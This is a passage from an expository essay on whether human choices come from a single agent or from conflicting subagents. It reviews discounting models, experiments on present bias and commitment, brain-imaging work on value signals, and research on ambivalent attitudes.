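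This model makes a more specific prediction than present bias. The share of its value that a reward keeps through each extra period of waiting rises from 70% to 76% to 81%, and approaches 90%. In Laibson's formula, this share rises once, after the first period, and then stays the same. Neither model allows a person to be more patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones.

Jackson and Yariv show that if subagents agree on a single discount rate to keep the person's choices consistent over time, she can end up rejecting an option they all prefer. In a version of their example, one subagent cares only about the first period, the other cares equally about all three, and they compromise on a discount factor of one half. They must choose between receiving 10, 10 and 10 units over the three periods and receiving 11, 4 and 16. The first subagent prefers the second stream because it gives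 11 units rather than 10 in the first period, and the other prefers it because it totals 31 rather than 30. With the compromise factor, however, the first stream is worth 17.5 and the second 17, so the person chooses the first. In general, a collective utility function that is time-consistent and respects unanimous wishes has to adopt one member's discount factor and ignore members who discount differently.

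Majority voting leads to a different kind of inconsistency. If we add a third stream of 12, 4 and 13 and a third subagent with a discount factor of one half, the majority prefers the second stream to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Experimenters could therefore use such streams to find out whether a person's subagents add up their utilities or vote.

People become present-biased when they have to balance the interests of others. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked participants to choose for groups whose members discounted at different rates. Three quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Their own impatience was not the cause, because the experimenters set the members' discount rates through the payment rules. But the experiment does not show that a person's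 own motives combine in the same way.

### Why the subagents might keep to their plan

Jackson and Yariv's subagents abandon their plan only if they return to equal weights each period. *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) showed that a group can keep to its plan if each member's weight is multiplied by that member's discount factor every period. After one period, the two subagents' weights would be in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, or about 36% and 64%. The person would then value 13.5 next period at 10.2 and wait for it, as planned. Disagreement between the subagents is enough to make her more patient about distant rewards than about immediate ones, but she changes her plan only if the impatient subagent regains its influence.

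A single agent can discount later rewards exactly as a group of subagents does. In a 1998 model by Peter Sozou, which Jackson and Yariv mention, a person doesn't know how likely a promised reward is to disappear while she waits. Suppose she thinks the reward's chance of surviving each period is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. Its overall chance of surviving one, two or three periods is then 70%, 53% or 42.7%. If the reward is still there after one period, she should raise her probability for the 90% case from 50% to 64%, the same weight that Millner and Heal's rule gives the patient subagent. She therefore keeps to her plan, whereas subagents whose weights are reset do not. To distinguish a single agent from these subagents, an experimenter has to ask the same person again when the date arrives.

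### Changes of plan and changes of circumstance

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, had economics students at the University of British Columbia choose between $100 at one date and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. They also made similar choices with stakes a tenth as large. The students received the money in their weekly classes, so collecting it took no extra effort.

| When they chose | Earlier payment | Later payment |
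|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Week 0 | Week 1 |
| Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
| Week 4 | Week 4 | Week 5 |

A student whose first two answers match has stationary preferences, meaning only the time between the payments matters to her. If the last two match, she is time-consistent. If the first and third match, she has time-invariant preferences, meaning she judges immediate payments the same way whatever the date. Any two of these properties imply the third.

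Many earlier studies compared only the first two answers and assumed that preferences were time-invariant. But a person's preferences can be non-stationary without any conflict between her selves. For example, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a person can have non-stationary preferences about when to drink wine without disagreeing with her future self about whether to drink it on a particular day.

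Halevy analysed the answers of 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in a second version. More than half were time-consistent, but only about three quarters of those had stationary preferences. The other time-consistent students treated the two dates differently and did not change their answers later. About half of the students who changed their plans had initially shown no present bias or other departure from stationarity.

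Laibson's formula cannot explain that last group, because under it, every change of plan comes from a departure from stationarity. Subagents who take turns can explain the group, since a student with a patient subagent in charge in week 0 and an impatient one in week 4 would have given stationary answers in week 0 but different answers a month later. An unexpected bill would have had the same effect on a single agent, and Halevy suggests that some students needed cash unexpectedly. Random errors could also have changed their answers. Repeating the experiment over many weeks while recording the students' bank balances would help show whether the changes followed their finances.

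### Money and effort

Choices between payments may reveal little about a person's impatience for consumption, because someone who receives $100 today does not have to spend it today. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) therefore studied both money and tedious work, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters. Participants divided the work between two dates, once in advance and again when the first date arrived. The second time, they left more of the work for the later date. The study estimated β at about 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money, where 1 means no present bias.

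A meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer found a similar pattern in 220 estimates from 28 articles, all based on experiments in which people divided a budget between dates. People were present-biased on average, and the estimates varied mainly with the type of reward. The difference between reward types shrank when the researchers corrected for signs that findings of present bias were more likely to be reported.

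Experiments on effort may understate present bias, because often only one of a participant's many choices is carried out, which makes the consequence of each choice uncertain. Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when the consequence was both immediate and certain. Experiments with money could also understate present bias if a payment promised "now" arrives later, because the choice then offers no immediate reward.

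This evidence favours some kind of present bias over a fixed discount rate with random errors, because random errors should lead people to move work both earlier and later. It does not favour successive selves over simultaneous ones. To test between those, researchers would need to offer the same person pairs of tasks at several distances in the future and see whether her patience rises once or keeps rising as the tasks get further away.

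### Discounting without delay

People also seem to become more patient as a delay gets longer. They demand a large reward for waiting a month, but much less than twelve times as much for waiting a year. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) tests whether this hyperbolic pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing delayed payments rather than from preferences about time.

In one study, 500 people made 18 choices about delayed money and 18 matching choices with no delay. For example, the match for $50 in 12 months was "$50 shrunk 12 times", by 4% each time, and paid immediately. That is worth about $31, and $50 shrunk 84 times is worth $1.62. Because payment is immediate, anyone who wants more money should give these values, however impatient they are.

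Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. Their apparent annual impatience fell by 4.8 percentage points for every 12 extra shrinkings and by 5.6 points for every extra year of real delay, so the pattern was 86% as strong without delay as with it. When Enke and colleagues fitted Laibson's formula to the choices without delay, they estimated β at 0.85, which would normally look like strong present bias.

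People who made larger errors in one task tended to discount more in the other, with a correlation of 0.34 between matching choices. In a separate experiment with delayed money, participants said how sure they were of each valuation and answered some questions twice. Among answers that were both certain and consistent, impatience fell about a tenth as much as it did among the rest. Writing payments or dates as sums to work out, and adding a time limit, made the pattern stronger.

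Disagreement between patient and impatient subagents could explain why people feel unsure, but it does not explain the shrinking payments, since every subagent should want the larger sum. In related work, Enke and Graeber found that people who were less certain of their choices were more likely to follow expert advice, which suggests that they doubted their own calculations.

Daniel Banki and colleagues criticized this method in a 2025 reply to an earlier study by Oprea, which had replaced gambles with riskless payments that were just as awkward to value. They argued that many participants had misunderstood the task, and that those who passed the comprehension questions showed the usual anomalies much more for gambles than for riskless payments. Confusion could also have inflated the errors with shrinking payments, but it would not so easily explain the results for certainty and for harder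 sums, which came from choices with ordinary delays.

Complexity does not explain the reversal that defines present bias. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months into the future, apparent annual impatience fell by 3 to 4 percentage points in their experiments with real or hypothetical delays. In the task without delay, the matching change raised apparent impatience by about 4 points. People who felt uncertain did not show a larger reversal. The reversal was much smaller than the hyperbolic pattern would suggest, so researchers who infer conflicting selves from that pattern alone will exaggerate the conflict. Jackson and Yariv's subagent model predicts both the pattern and the reversal, but only the reversal still provides much evidence for it.

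### What a wish for commitment shows

Someone who expects to abandon her plan has a reason to bind herself to it. Augenblick and colleagues let participants raise the chance that their earlier division of the work, rather than a later one, would be carried out. When this was free, 59% chose it, and they tended to show more present bias than the others. Few would pay even 25 cents for it.

A person may have conflicting subagents and still be willing to pay little for commitment. Suppose the person with two subagents can commit today to taking 13.5 in two periods instead of 10 in one. The patient subagent gains 1.94 units and the impatient one loses 1.63, so the average gain is only 0.16. If each subagent had a veto, the impatient one would refuse the commitment even if it were free. Demand for commitment therefore depends on how the subagents' preferences are combined, as well as on the conflict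 between them.

*Self-Control at Work* reports a year-long experiment in which some data entry workers chose contracts that paid less for low output and no more for high output. Their output increased. Workers also put in more effort as payday approached, and those with a stronger payday effect responded more to the contracts. This link grew with experience, so the workers were probably not just confused by the offer.

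Confusion seems more important in other cases. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment on gym attendance, about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. A wish to overcome laziness cannot explain both choices. People may also fail to ask for commitment because they do not foresee their own reversals. Freeman and Laughren study this by observing when people choose to complete a task they could put off, without offering them commitment.

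Even a clear and well-informed wish for commitment does not require more than one set of preferences. In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described a person with a single consistent ranking of menus, who dislikes having to resist temptation. She values a menu at

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options on the menu, u measures how good an option is for her when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose the woman in the canteen gives salad a u of 6 and a v of 0, and fries a u of 4 and a v of 1. A menu with only salad is worth 6 to her, and one with only fries is worth 4. With both on offer, she picks the salad, because 6 + 0 is more than 4 + 1, but the menu is worth only 6 − 1 = 5. She would give up as much as one unit to have the fries removed, although she never eats them.

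The u and v in Gul and Pesendorfer's model could be read as two subagents, although the model has only one agent. Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model gives menus the same values if resisting temptation lowers utility in proportion to the temptation resisted, so a wish for commitment can't distinguish the two models. A wish to remove an option that no self would choose can count against Strotz's and Laibson's models of successive selves, which give no reason to remove it. An experimenter could find people who reliably pick the salad when fries are available, then ask what they would pay for a menu without fries. If they would pay more than they would to remove an equally unwanted but untempting dish, their choices would support the claim that resisting temptation lowers utility, but wouldn't show whether the mind has one agent or two parts.

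## Brain recordings during choice

A model with one agent and a model with two selves can predict that a person will pay the same amount to remove fries from a menu, so choices alone cannot show which model describes the person's mind. Brain recordings might, because they give evidence about how the brain reaches a choice. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of a trained billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he understood geometry, whether or not he does. Similarly, a person might choose as if she were maximising one utility function, or as if two selves were bargaining, when her brain does neither.

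Under the common-currency hypothesis, the brain places every option on a single scale of value and compares them. Recordings should then show one signal that rises with how much the person wants an option, whether it is food, money or company. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that neuroscientists expected to find such a scale somewhere in the nervous system because internally consistent choices require one.

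The rival hypothesis is that several systems value the same options differently. If so, recordings should show at least two value signals that can conflict, and the balance between them should predict the choice.

### Two systems for immediate and delayed money

In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen reported evidence for two systems. They suspected that the two parameters in Laibson's discounting formula, β for present bias and δ for ordinary impatience, reflected different parts of the brain. Fourteen people chose between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one during fMRI scans, which measure blood oxygen as an indirect sign of nerve-cell activity. The payments ranged from $5 to $40, with delivery between the same day and six weeks later, and each person received one of the payments they had chosen.

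The analysis had three steps:

1. The researchers looked for regions that were more active when one of the payments was available that day. They found several, including the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, along its midline. They called these β areas.
2. They looked for regions that were equally active whatever the delay, and kept those that were more active when the choice was difficult. This left parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which they called δ areas.
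3. They compared the two groups of regions in choices that included an immediate payment. The δ areas were more active than the β areas when people chose to wait, and about equally active when they did not.

In a 2004 *Harvard Gazette* article, Cohen said studies like this one illustrate that "we are rarely of one mind". *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the findings to thirsty people who chose between small amounts of juice or water over delays of minutes.

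A single agent could produce the same pattern. Immediate money is worth more to anyone who discounts, so a single value signal would also be stronger when an immediate payment was on offer. The researchers tried to remove this effect statistically, but they assumed the same discount rate for everyone, 7.5% a week, or about 14% over two weeks. In a similar later experiment, a payment lost 62% of its value over two weeks for the most impatient participant and less than 1% for the most patient. Activity in the δ areas is also ambiguous, because a single agent would have to think harder about difficult choices too.

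### One signal that follows each person's discounting

In *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, Kable and Glimcher (2007) kept the immediate payment at $20 in every choice and varied only the delayed payment. Its amount ranged from $20.25 to $110, and its delay from six hours to 180 days. If the β areas responded only to the value of immediate rewards, their activity should not have depended on the delayed payment.

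The researchers first estimated how steeply each person discounted delayed payments, from choices made in three sessions outside the scanner. A payment due in D days was worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value, where a higher k means less patience. The most patient person preferred $21 in a month to $20 now, while the most impatient preferred $20 now to $68 in a month. They then scanned the ten of the 12 volunteers whose discount rates were stable.

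Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose with the value each person placed on the delayed payment. It tracked this value more closely than it tracked the payment's amount, its delay or the person's final choice. People who discounted delayed payments more steeply in their choices also showed steeper discounting in their brain activity.

Kable and Glimcher also described each person as the average of two discounters, one impatient and one patient. This model has the same structure as Jackson and Yariv's group of two equally weighted subagents, and it fitted people's choices as well as the single curve did. The researchers then checked whether brain activity followed the average or one of the two components. The table gives the median difference between the discount rate in brain activity and each of the three rates. A negative number means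 that the rate in brain activity was lower, which indicates more patience.

| Compared with | Regions chosen because they followed value | Regions chosen independently of discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| The person's overall discount rate | −0.0006 (p = 0.91) | −0.0006 (p = 0.77) |
| The impatient component | −0.0081 (p = 0.001) | −0.0088 (p = 0.23) |
| The patient component | +0.0024 (p < 0.0001) | +0.0016 (p = 0.003) |

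The second column of numbers is the fairer test, since regions chosen for following a person's value are bound to match it fairly well. In that column, the difference from the impatient component is not statistically significant. Kable and Glimcher write that their results falsify the hypothesis of an impulsive system in these regions. The results show that the regions respond to delayed money, but are weaker evidence that the regions do not favour immediate money. The comparison with the two components covers only eight people, because the other two people's choices showed no sign of a second discounter.

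Their experiment always included an immediate payment, so it could not show what happens when both payments are delayed. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, Kable and Glimcher (2010) found that activity in these regions followed the value of both immediate and delayed rewards. They proposed that people discount from the earliest date on offer instead of from today, and that a few valuation regions serve as a "final common pathway" to choice.

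This proposal predicts different choices from discounting that starts today. Suppose a woman has a k of 0.0097, which is typical of the people in the 2007 study. She values $25 in 30 days at $19.36, so she takes $20 now. Then both payments are moved 60 days further away. If she discounts from today, she should wait for the $25, because she now values it at $13.35 and the $20 at $12.64. If she discounts from the earliest available date, she should take the $20 again. In *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, Glimcher, Kable and Louie report that ten people's choices departed significantly from the predictions of both the standard economic model and models of inner conflict. Discounting from the earliest date would also explain why present bias is so weak in experiments with money, though not why it is stronger in experiments with tedious work.

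Later studies give each side some support. *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards* (Luo, Ainslie and colleagues, 2009) reports a bias towards immediate rewards over delayed rewards that people had judged equally attractive. A signal that only followed preference would not show this bias. In *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015), activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum did not differ between rewards due in 10 days and in 100 days. But the participants weren't making choices and might have ignored the difference in delay.

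A 2024 meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, found that the regions associated with impatient choices largely overlapped with those whose activity tracks subjective value. It found no region consistently associated with patient choices, which may reflect differences between the studies but leaves the proposed patient system with little support. The evidence as a whole counts against a system that values only immediate rewards, though a general value signal could still include an extra response to immediacy.

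### Food, faces and money on one scale

Other researchers looked for a brain signal common to different kinds of reward. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) describes a study by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how much people would pay for snacks, trinkets and monetary gambles. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (2015) found a similar pattern across four categories of goods, which held when the researchers left out any one category.

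Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued for a common currency in a 2012 review. In 2013, a meta-analysis by Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable distinguished regions whose activity tracks how good an option is from regions whose activity tracks how much it matters, whether good or bad. Attractive rewards also attract attention, so a study that offers only rewards cannot separate value from importance. A region that responds strongly to both a large prize and a painful shock is signalling importance. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) adds that overlapping activity is consistent with a common currency but does not prove it. Each point in a brain scan covers a huge number of cells, so separate groups of cells for food and money could look like one signal.

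The most useful evidence concerns trade-offs. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) questions the idea of a common currency, but it cites a study in which part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces. Tracking an exchange rate is closer to what a common currency has to do than responding to each reward separately.

Meta-analyses also have to combine very different tasks. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, worried that this variety could distort the results, so they used only studies in which people stated what they would pay in one type of auction. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 experiments and found considerable overlap between the regions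 whose activity tracks value and those that are active at rest. In their framing experiment, Li and colleagues treated activity like that of a resting brain as a sign of low effort. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex could therefore mean either that an option is valuable or that the person isn't thinking hard.

### The case against value signals

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally computes values. They use "value" to mean a single number for how much an item is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They think people can work out such numbers when necessary but usually choose in other ways.

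Much of Hayden and Niv's argument concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, where researchers have recorded from single cells in monkeys. According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), one group of cells there tracks the value of an individual juice on offer, a second tracks which juice the monkey chooses, and a third tracks the value of the chosen juice. These look like the input and output of a comparison. Hayden and Niv reply that in the study that first reported value cells, the cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. The cells may have signalled which reward the monkey preferred, after some other process had compared the rewards. Some later studies found more stable responses, but most found that the responses depended on the alternatives.

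Hayden and Niv also point out that most cells in this region show no relationship to value, and that some fire less for better options. Cells that only identify the options could produce this mixture by chance. If a cell responds differently to each of three options for reasons unrelated to value, there is still a one in three chance that its responses rise or fall steadily from the worst option to the best.

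They propose a stricter test. If cells encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce a response similar to that for a single offer of 0.10 ml, even when the monkey has never seen the combination. To their knowledge, nobody had run this test by 2021.

An animal can learn to choose well without storing a value for each action. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An algorithm that strengthens an action when it brings more juice than expected, and weakens it when it brings less, may end up always choosing the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Nobody could tell from these weights that the fourth action was just as good or that the first was the worst.

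This kind of learning can also produce inconsistent preferences without any conflict between subagents. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between options from different pairs, they tended to prefer the better punishing option to the worse rewarding one. People might choose an occasional punishment over an occasional reward if they had learned only which option to pick within each pair, and not the value of each option.

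Sripada (2026) replies in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that this kind of learning still depends on a common currency, because the brain has to add up rewards as different as food and safety to decide how much to strengthen an action. The brain may therefore use a common scale during learning and no longer need one when choosing. People also use shortcuts that ignore overall value, but Sripada cites evidence that they learn which shortcuts to use by weighing accuracy against time and effort.

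He also denies that inconsistent choices are evidence against a common currency. In decision field theory, the comparisons between options all add to totals on one scale, but switching attention still produces the similarity effect. If he is right, someone can have both a common scale in her brain and inconsistent preferences, so finding one would not rule out the other.

Sripada argues that his view is falsifiable because researchers could overturn most of the mechanisms it relies on. But that would take a great deal of evidence. Also, because the view extends the common currency from choice to learning and to the selection of shortcuts, no single recording made during a choice can weaken it much.

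Experiments that interfere with the brain have not settled the matter either. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites electrical stimulation experiments as evidence that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex help cause choices. However, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off the middle part of this region left choices unchanged. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that damage to the region has had conflicting effects and that several other regions also carry value signals.

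Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe an alternative view in which the orbitofrontal cortex represents how a task works, and value is only one of the things this representation helps to predict. The value theory still has substantial support. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) reviews evidence for it, including cells whose response to a smell fades once an animal has drunk its fill of the matching juice. This fading is equally consistent with a hungry subagent and with a single agent whose tastes depend on its state.

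### Habit and planning as separate systems

Habit and planning are another possible pair of systems. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a "two-step" task in which the two would produce different choices. The task works like a choice between two doors. The left door leads to a red room 70% of the time and to a blue room otherwise, and the right door does the reverse. Each room contains two boxes, and each box's chance of holding a prize changes slowly.

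Suppose a player takes the left door, happens to reach the blue room and wins a prize. Someone acting from habit should take the left door again because a reward followed that choice. A planner should switch to the right door, which more often leads to the blue room. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices looked like a mixture of the two. Activity in the ventral striatum also reflected both kinds of learning, so even this study did not find a habit system and a planning system in separate parts of the brain.

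The apparent mixture of planning and habit may be partly due to misunderstanding. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed that someone who only plans can appear to act partly from habit if she misunderstands the task. For example, a player who thinks the doors themselves affect the prizes has a reason to repeat a door that was followed by a win. When Feher da Silva and Hare explained the task more thoroughly, people's choices looked almost entirely like planning. Researchers should therefore find out what participants believe about a task before attributing their choices to two systems.

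Even if habit and planning are separate systems, they need not be subagents. Both learn from the same rewards, and they may disagree only because the habit is out of date. For example, someone going to the beach on a Saturday might drive towards her old office out of habit, without any part of her preferring the office to the beach.

The two systems may also produce answers that the brain cannot compare directly. In Sripada's example, planning gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a system that has learned which action to take, but not what each option is worth, recommends B. He suggests that the brain compares the systems instead of the options, according to how accurate, fast and demanding each has been. He cites experiments in which people planned more when accuracy earned larger rewards, but only if planning made them more accurate. A single agent who manages her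 own effort would do the same, so this behavior is closer to bounded rationality than to a dispute between parts that want different things.

### Where subagents' bids could be combined

A common value signal is compatible with subagent models, because it could arise where the brain combines the subagents' preferences. In the discounting example, the impatient subagent values 13.5 units next period at 6.75, and the patient subagent values them at 12.15. A recording made after the brain had combined the two would show only their average, 9.45. Kable and Glimcher found that brain activity followed people's overall discount rate, as expected from such a recording, but a single agent with the same discount curve would give the same result.

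Similarly, someone who recorded only the total scores of Dulberg and colleagues' simulated agent would find a common currency and might not realize that four networks had produced those scores. Sotala's account of competing bids in the basal ganglia also allows bids from different systems to be compared on one scale.

A common signal does help to test how subagents combine their preferences. If it guides the choice and a large enough gain for one motive always outweighs a small loss for another, no motive has a veto. The study of money and faces is therefore some evidence against a veto committee for that kind of trade-off. It is also evidence against majority voting, which ignores how strongly each subagent cares.

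Refuting the claim that the subagents are parts of her brain would require recordings from before their preferences are combined. The theorist would first have to name the subagents and estimate their rankings from simpler choices. In the example, if both subagents are active at once, recordings should show two signals, one favoring 10 units now and the other favoring 13.5 units next period, and their relative strength should predict which she chooses. If recordings sensitive enough to detect both signals showed only their average at every stage, that would count strongly against the claim, though the model might still describe her choices.

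Finding signals for both taste and health would be less decisive, because a single agent who weighs the two also has to represent each of them. When Kable and Glimcher mapped activity that tracked the impatient or the patient component of value, they found largely the same regions as for the combined value, partly because the three values are correlated. They compared discount rates only within those regions, where subagents would be hardest to detect.

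If subagents take turns and each stays in charge for several choices, brain activity before the options appear should predict which preference ordering the person will follow in the next few choices. To rule out a passing mood as the explanation, researchers would also have to measure mood and show that the brain activity predicts the person's choices better.

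## Self-reported ambivalence and later changes of preference

Researchers can also ask people about their conflicting evaluations, but a single scale from "very bad" to "very good" is not enough to detect them. Priester and Petty (1996) give the example of Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it. Psychologists call this ambivalence, which means holding strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing at once. If Hamlet marked the middle of the scale, he would look indifferent.

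To measure ambivalence, researchers ask people to rate the good and the bad in something separately. For *Psychological determinants of spring festival homecoming* (2026), people rated the benefits of not travelling home during the pandemic, such as a lower risk of infection, and the costs, such as disrupted plans. The study combined the two ratings with the most popular formula, often called the Griffin formula:

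ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|,

where P is the positive rating and N the negative one. Ambivalence is therefore high when both ratings are strong and similar. An older formula, published by Kaplan in 1972, uses the sum of the ratings instead of their average, and always gives twice the weaker rating.

| Positive rating | Negative rating | Net attitude | Griffin score | Kaplan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
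| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Researchers can also ask people directly how torn they feel. Someone can have strong mixed evaluations without feeling torn, and the usual explanation is that people feel torn only when both sides come to mind together. Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna studied this in *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency* by timing how quickly people's conflicting evaluations of abortion and capital punishment came to mind. In subagent models, subagents that are active at the same time could make a person feel torn, but if they take turns, she might change her mind completely without ever feeling conflicted.

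### Two people with the same net attitude

Suppose one person rates both the good and the bad in something at 4, and another rates both at 1. Both have a net attitude of zero, so on a noise account in which only net value matters, their later ratings should be equally unstable. If each person instead has a positive and a negative subagent that take turns, the first person's overall rating should swing between +4 and −4, and the second person's only between +1 and −1.

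A question that allows only "for" or "against" would not reveal this difference, since both people would answer "for" half the time on either account. It would be more informative for two people who lean slightly toward "for", such as one with positive and negative ratings of 4 and 3 and another with ratings of 1 and 0. In a Fechner model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person answers "for" 84% of the time and gives different answers on two occasions 27% of the time. If subagents take turns in proportion to their strength, the first person gives different answers 49% of the time, while the second always answers "for" because they have no negative subagent.

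Finding more change in the first person would refute only the simplest noise account. A single agent might waver more because she makes larger errors when she judges larger benefits and costs. Subagents whose preferences add up with fixed weights would not make her waver at all.

### Studies that ask the same people again

The evidence that ambivalent attitudes change more is mixed. In 2000 the psychologists Armitage and Conner found, in a study of 346 people, that ambivalence was unrelated to the stability of attitudes, although less ambivalent attitudes predicted behaviour better. In their second study, of 344 people, a persuasive message changed ambivalent attitudes more than others. Ambivalence may therefore make people easier to persuade without making their attitudes less stable otherwise. This pattern would fit a model in which subagents' influence depends on reminders better than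 one in which subagents take over at random. It would fit a single agent who finds the arguments evenly balanced as well as it fits the reminder model.

Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, cite two more studies that found no link between ambivalence and instability, and two that found a link, including a 2005 panel study by Craig, Martinez and Kane. Luttrell and colleagues suspected that the results differ because the effect of ambivalence depends on how certain people are of their views.

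They had tested this in 2016 in three studies of college students' attitudes toward organic food, alcohol and the presidential candidate Mitt Romney. Students who were more certain of their attitudes changed them less if the attitudes were one-sided, but more if the attitudes were highly ambivalent.

The 2020 paper tested the same idea using a survey of Florida voters about abortion. Interviewers reached 708 voters in early 1999 and about 60% of them again in June. Of the 418 whose answers could be compared, 75% gave the same answer both times, and 41 switched between "pro-choice" and "pro-life". In the first interview, voters also rated how much they agreed that they sometimes had "mixed feelings and beliefs" about abortion and that their views were "absolutely correct".

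Among the most certain voters, each extra point on the five-point scale of mixed feelings raised the odds of a changed answer by about 54%. Among voters whose certainty was one standard deviation below average, each point raised the odds by about 7%, which was not statistically significant. When voters' feelings were not very mixed, those who were more certain were less likely to change their answers. When their feelings were very mixed, certainty made no significant difference, so the reversal found among students did not clearly recur.

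If certainty means small errors, a noise account predicts that it makes everyone's answers more stable. Subagents that take turns could explain why this doesn't happen for everyone, because each might be sure of its view while in charge. Luttrell and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't need subagents, in which certainty makes people trust whichever reaction comes to mind, so a person with mixed reactions gives a different confident answer each time.

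The survey also asked voters whether they sometimes felt "torn" between the two sides. Those who felt more torn were more likely to change their answer. By my calculation, a one-standard-deviation difference in feeling torn predicted change at least as strongly as the same difference in mixed feelings. Many of the people who changed had therefore noticed a conflict beforehand, which one would not expect if subagents took turns without being aware of each other. But certainty did not alter the effect of feeling torn.

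None of this evidence compares people with equal net attitudes. Voters did not rate the arguments for each side separately, and those with mixed feelings were probably closer to an even balance. A Fechner model predicts that people closer to an even balance will change their answers more often. The study by Craig, Martinez and Kane may not be independent evidence, since Kane also produced the Florida survey.

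A more recent study, *Felt Ambivalence Weakens the Attitude–Intention Pathway for Regular Leisure-Time Physical Activity* (2026), followed Chinese adolescents over three waves. Each extra point of positive attitude towards exercise was associated with a 0.67-point higher intention to exercise at the next wave among less ambivalent adolescents, compared with 0.49 points among more ambivalent ones. Ambivalence on its own had no significant effect on intention. Attitudes thus predicted later intentions less strongly among the more ambivalent adolescents, but their attitudes need not have changed. These adolescents may have given their attitudes less weight from the start.

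### Neutral people with high scores

The Griffin formula rates someone with no feelings about a topic as more ambivalent (a score of 0) than someone who is firmly in favour (−2). If a study includes many people of both kinds, its "ambivalent" participants will change their answers more often even if none of them has any inner conflict. A seminar paper, *Attitude Instability Due to Ambivalence*, makes a similar objection to research on political attitudes. It argues that the usual measures of ambivalence may detect neutrality instead, and that the usual tests cannot tell the two apart.

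Locke and Braun (2009), in *Ambivalence versus Valence*, found another problem when they asked 286 American students about six behaviours, including exercising and cheating. The more ambivalent students exercised less and cheated more. But students who mainly liked exercise outnumbered those who mainly disliked it by 51 to 1, and among people who are mostly positive, the Griffin score is almost the same as the negative rating (the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97). The exercise result therefore mostly meant that students who saw more wrong with exercise did less of it. For cheating, the negative students outnumbered the positive ones by 29 to 1, so the score mostly measured how much good they saw in it. These results therefore don't show that ambivalence itself weakens good habits or encourages bad ones.

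Locke and Braun recommend first using the positive and negative ratings separately to predict an outcome, then checking whether their combination adds anything. The combination explained less than an additional 1% of the variation in the students' past and intended behaviour. It explained an additional 1.3% to 6.6% of the variation in reports of conflicted feelings for five of the six behaviours, though some of these gains were only marginally significant. The conflict between the ratings was thus more closely related to students' feelings than to their behaviour. Researchers could use the same method to predict changes of attitude, which would come close to the test with equal net attitudes.

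Direct questions have problems too. Martinez, Gainous and Craig (2012), in *Measuring ambivalence about government in the 2006 ANES Pilot Study*, compared three measures of ambivalence and found that none did particularly well in tests of validity. Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, point out that people may also exaggerate their ambivalence on controversial topics to make a good impression.

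### Sampling from a store of considerations

Only about half of people give the same answer to a political question when asked again six months later, and about 30% would do so by chance. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) explains this without subagents. In its model, most people have a store of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side of an issue. When asked a question, they average the few considerations that come to mind. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but those they have thought about recently are more likely to.

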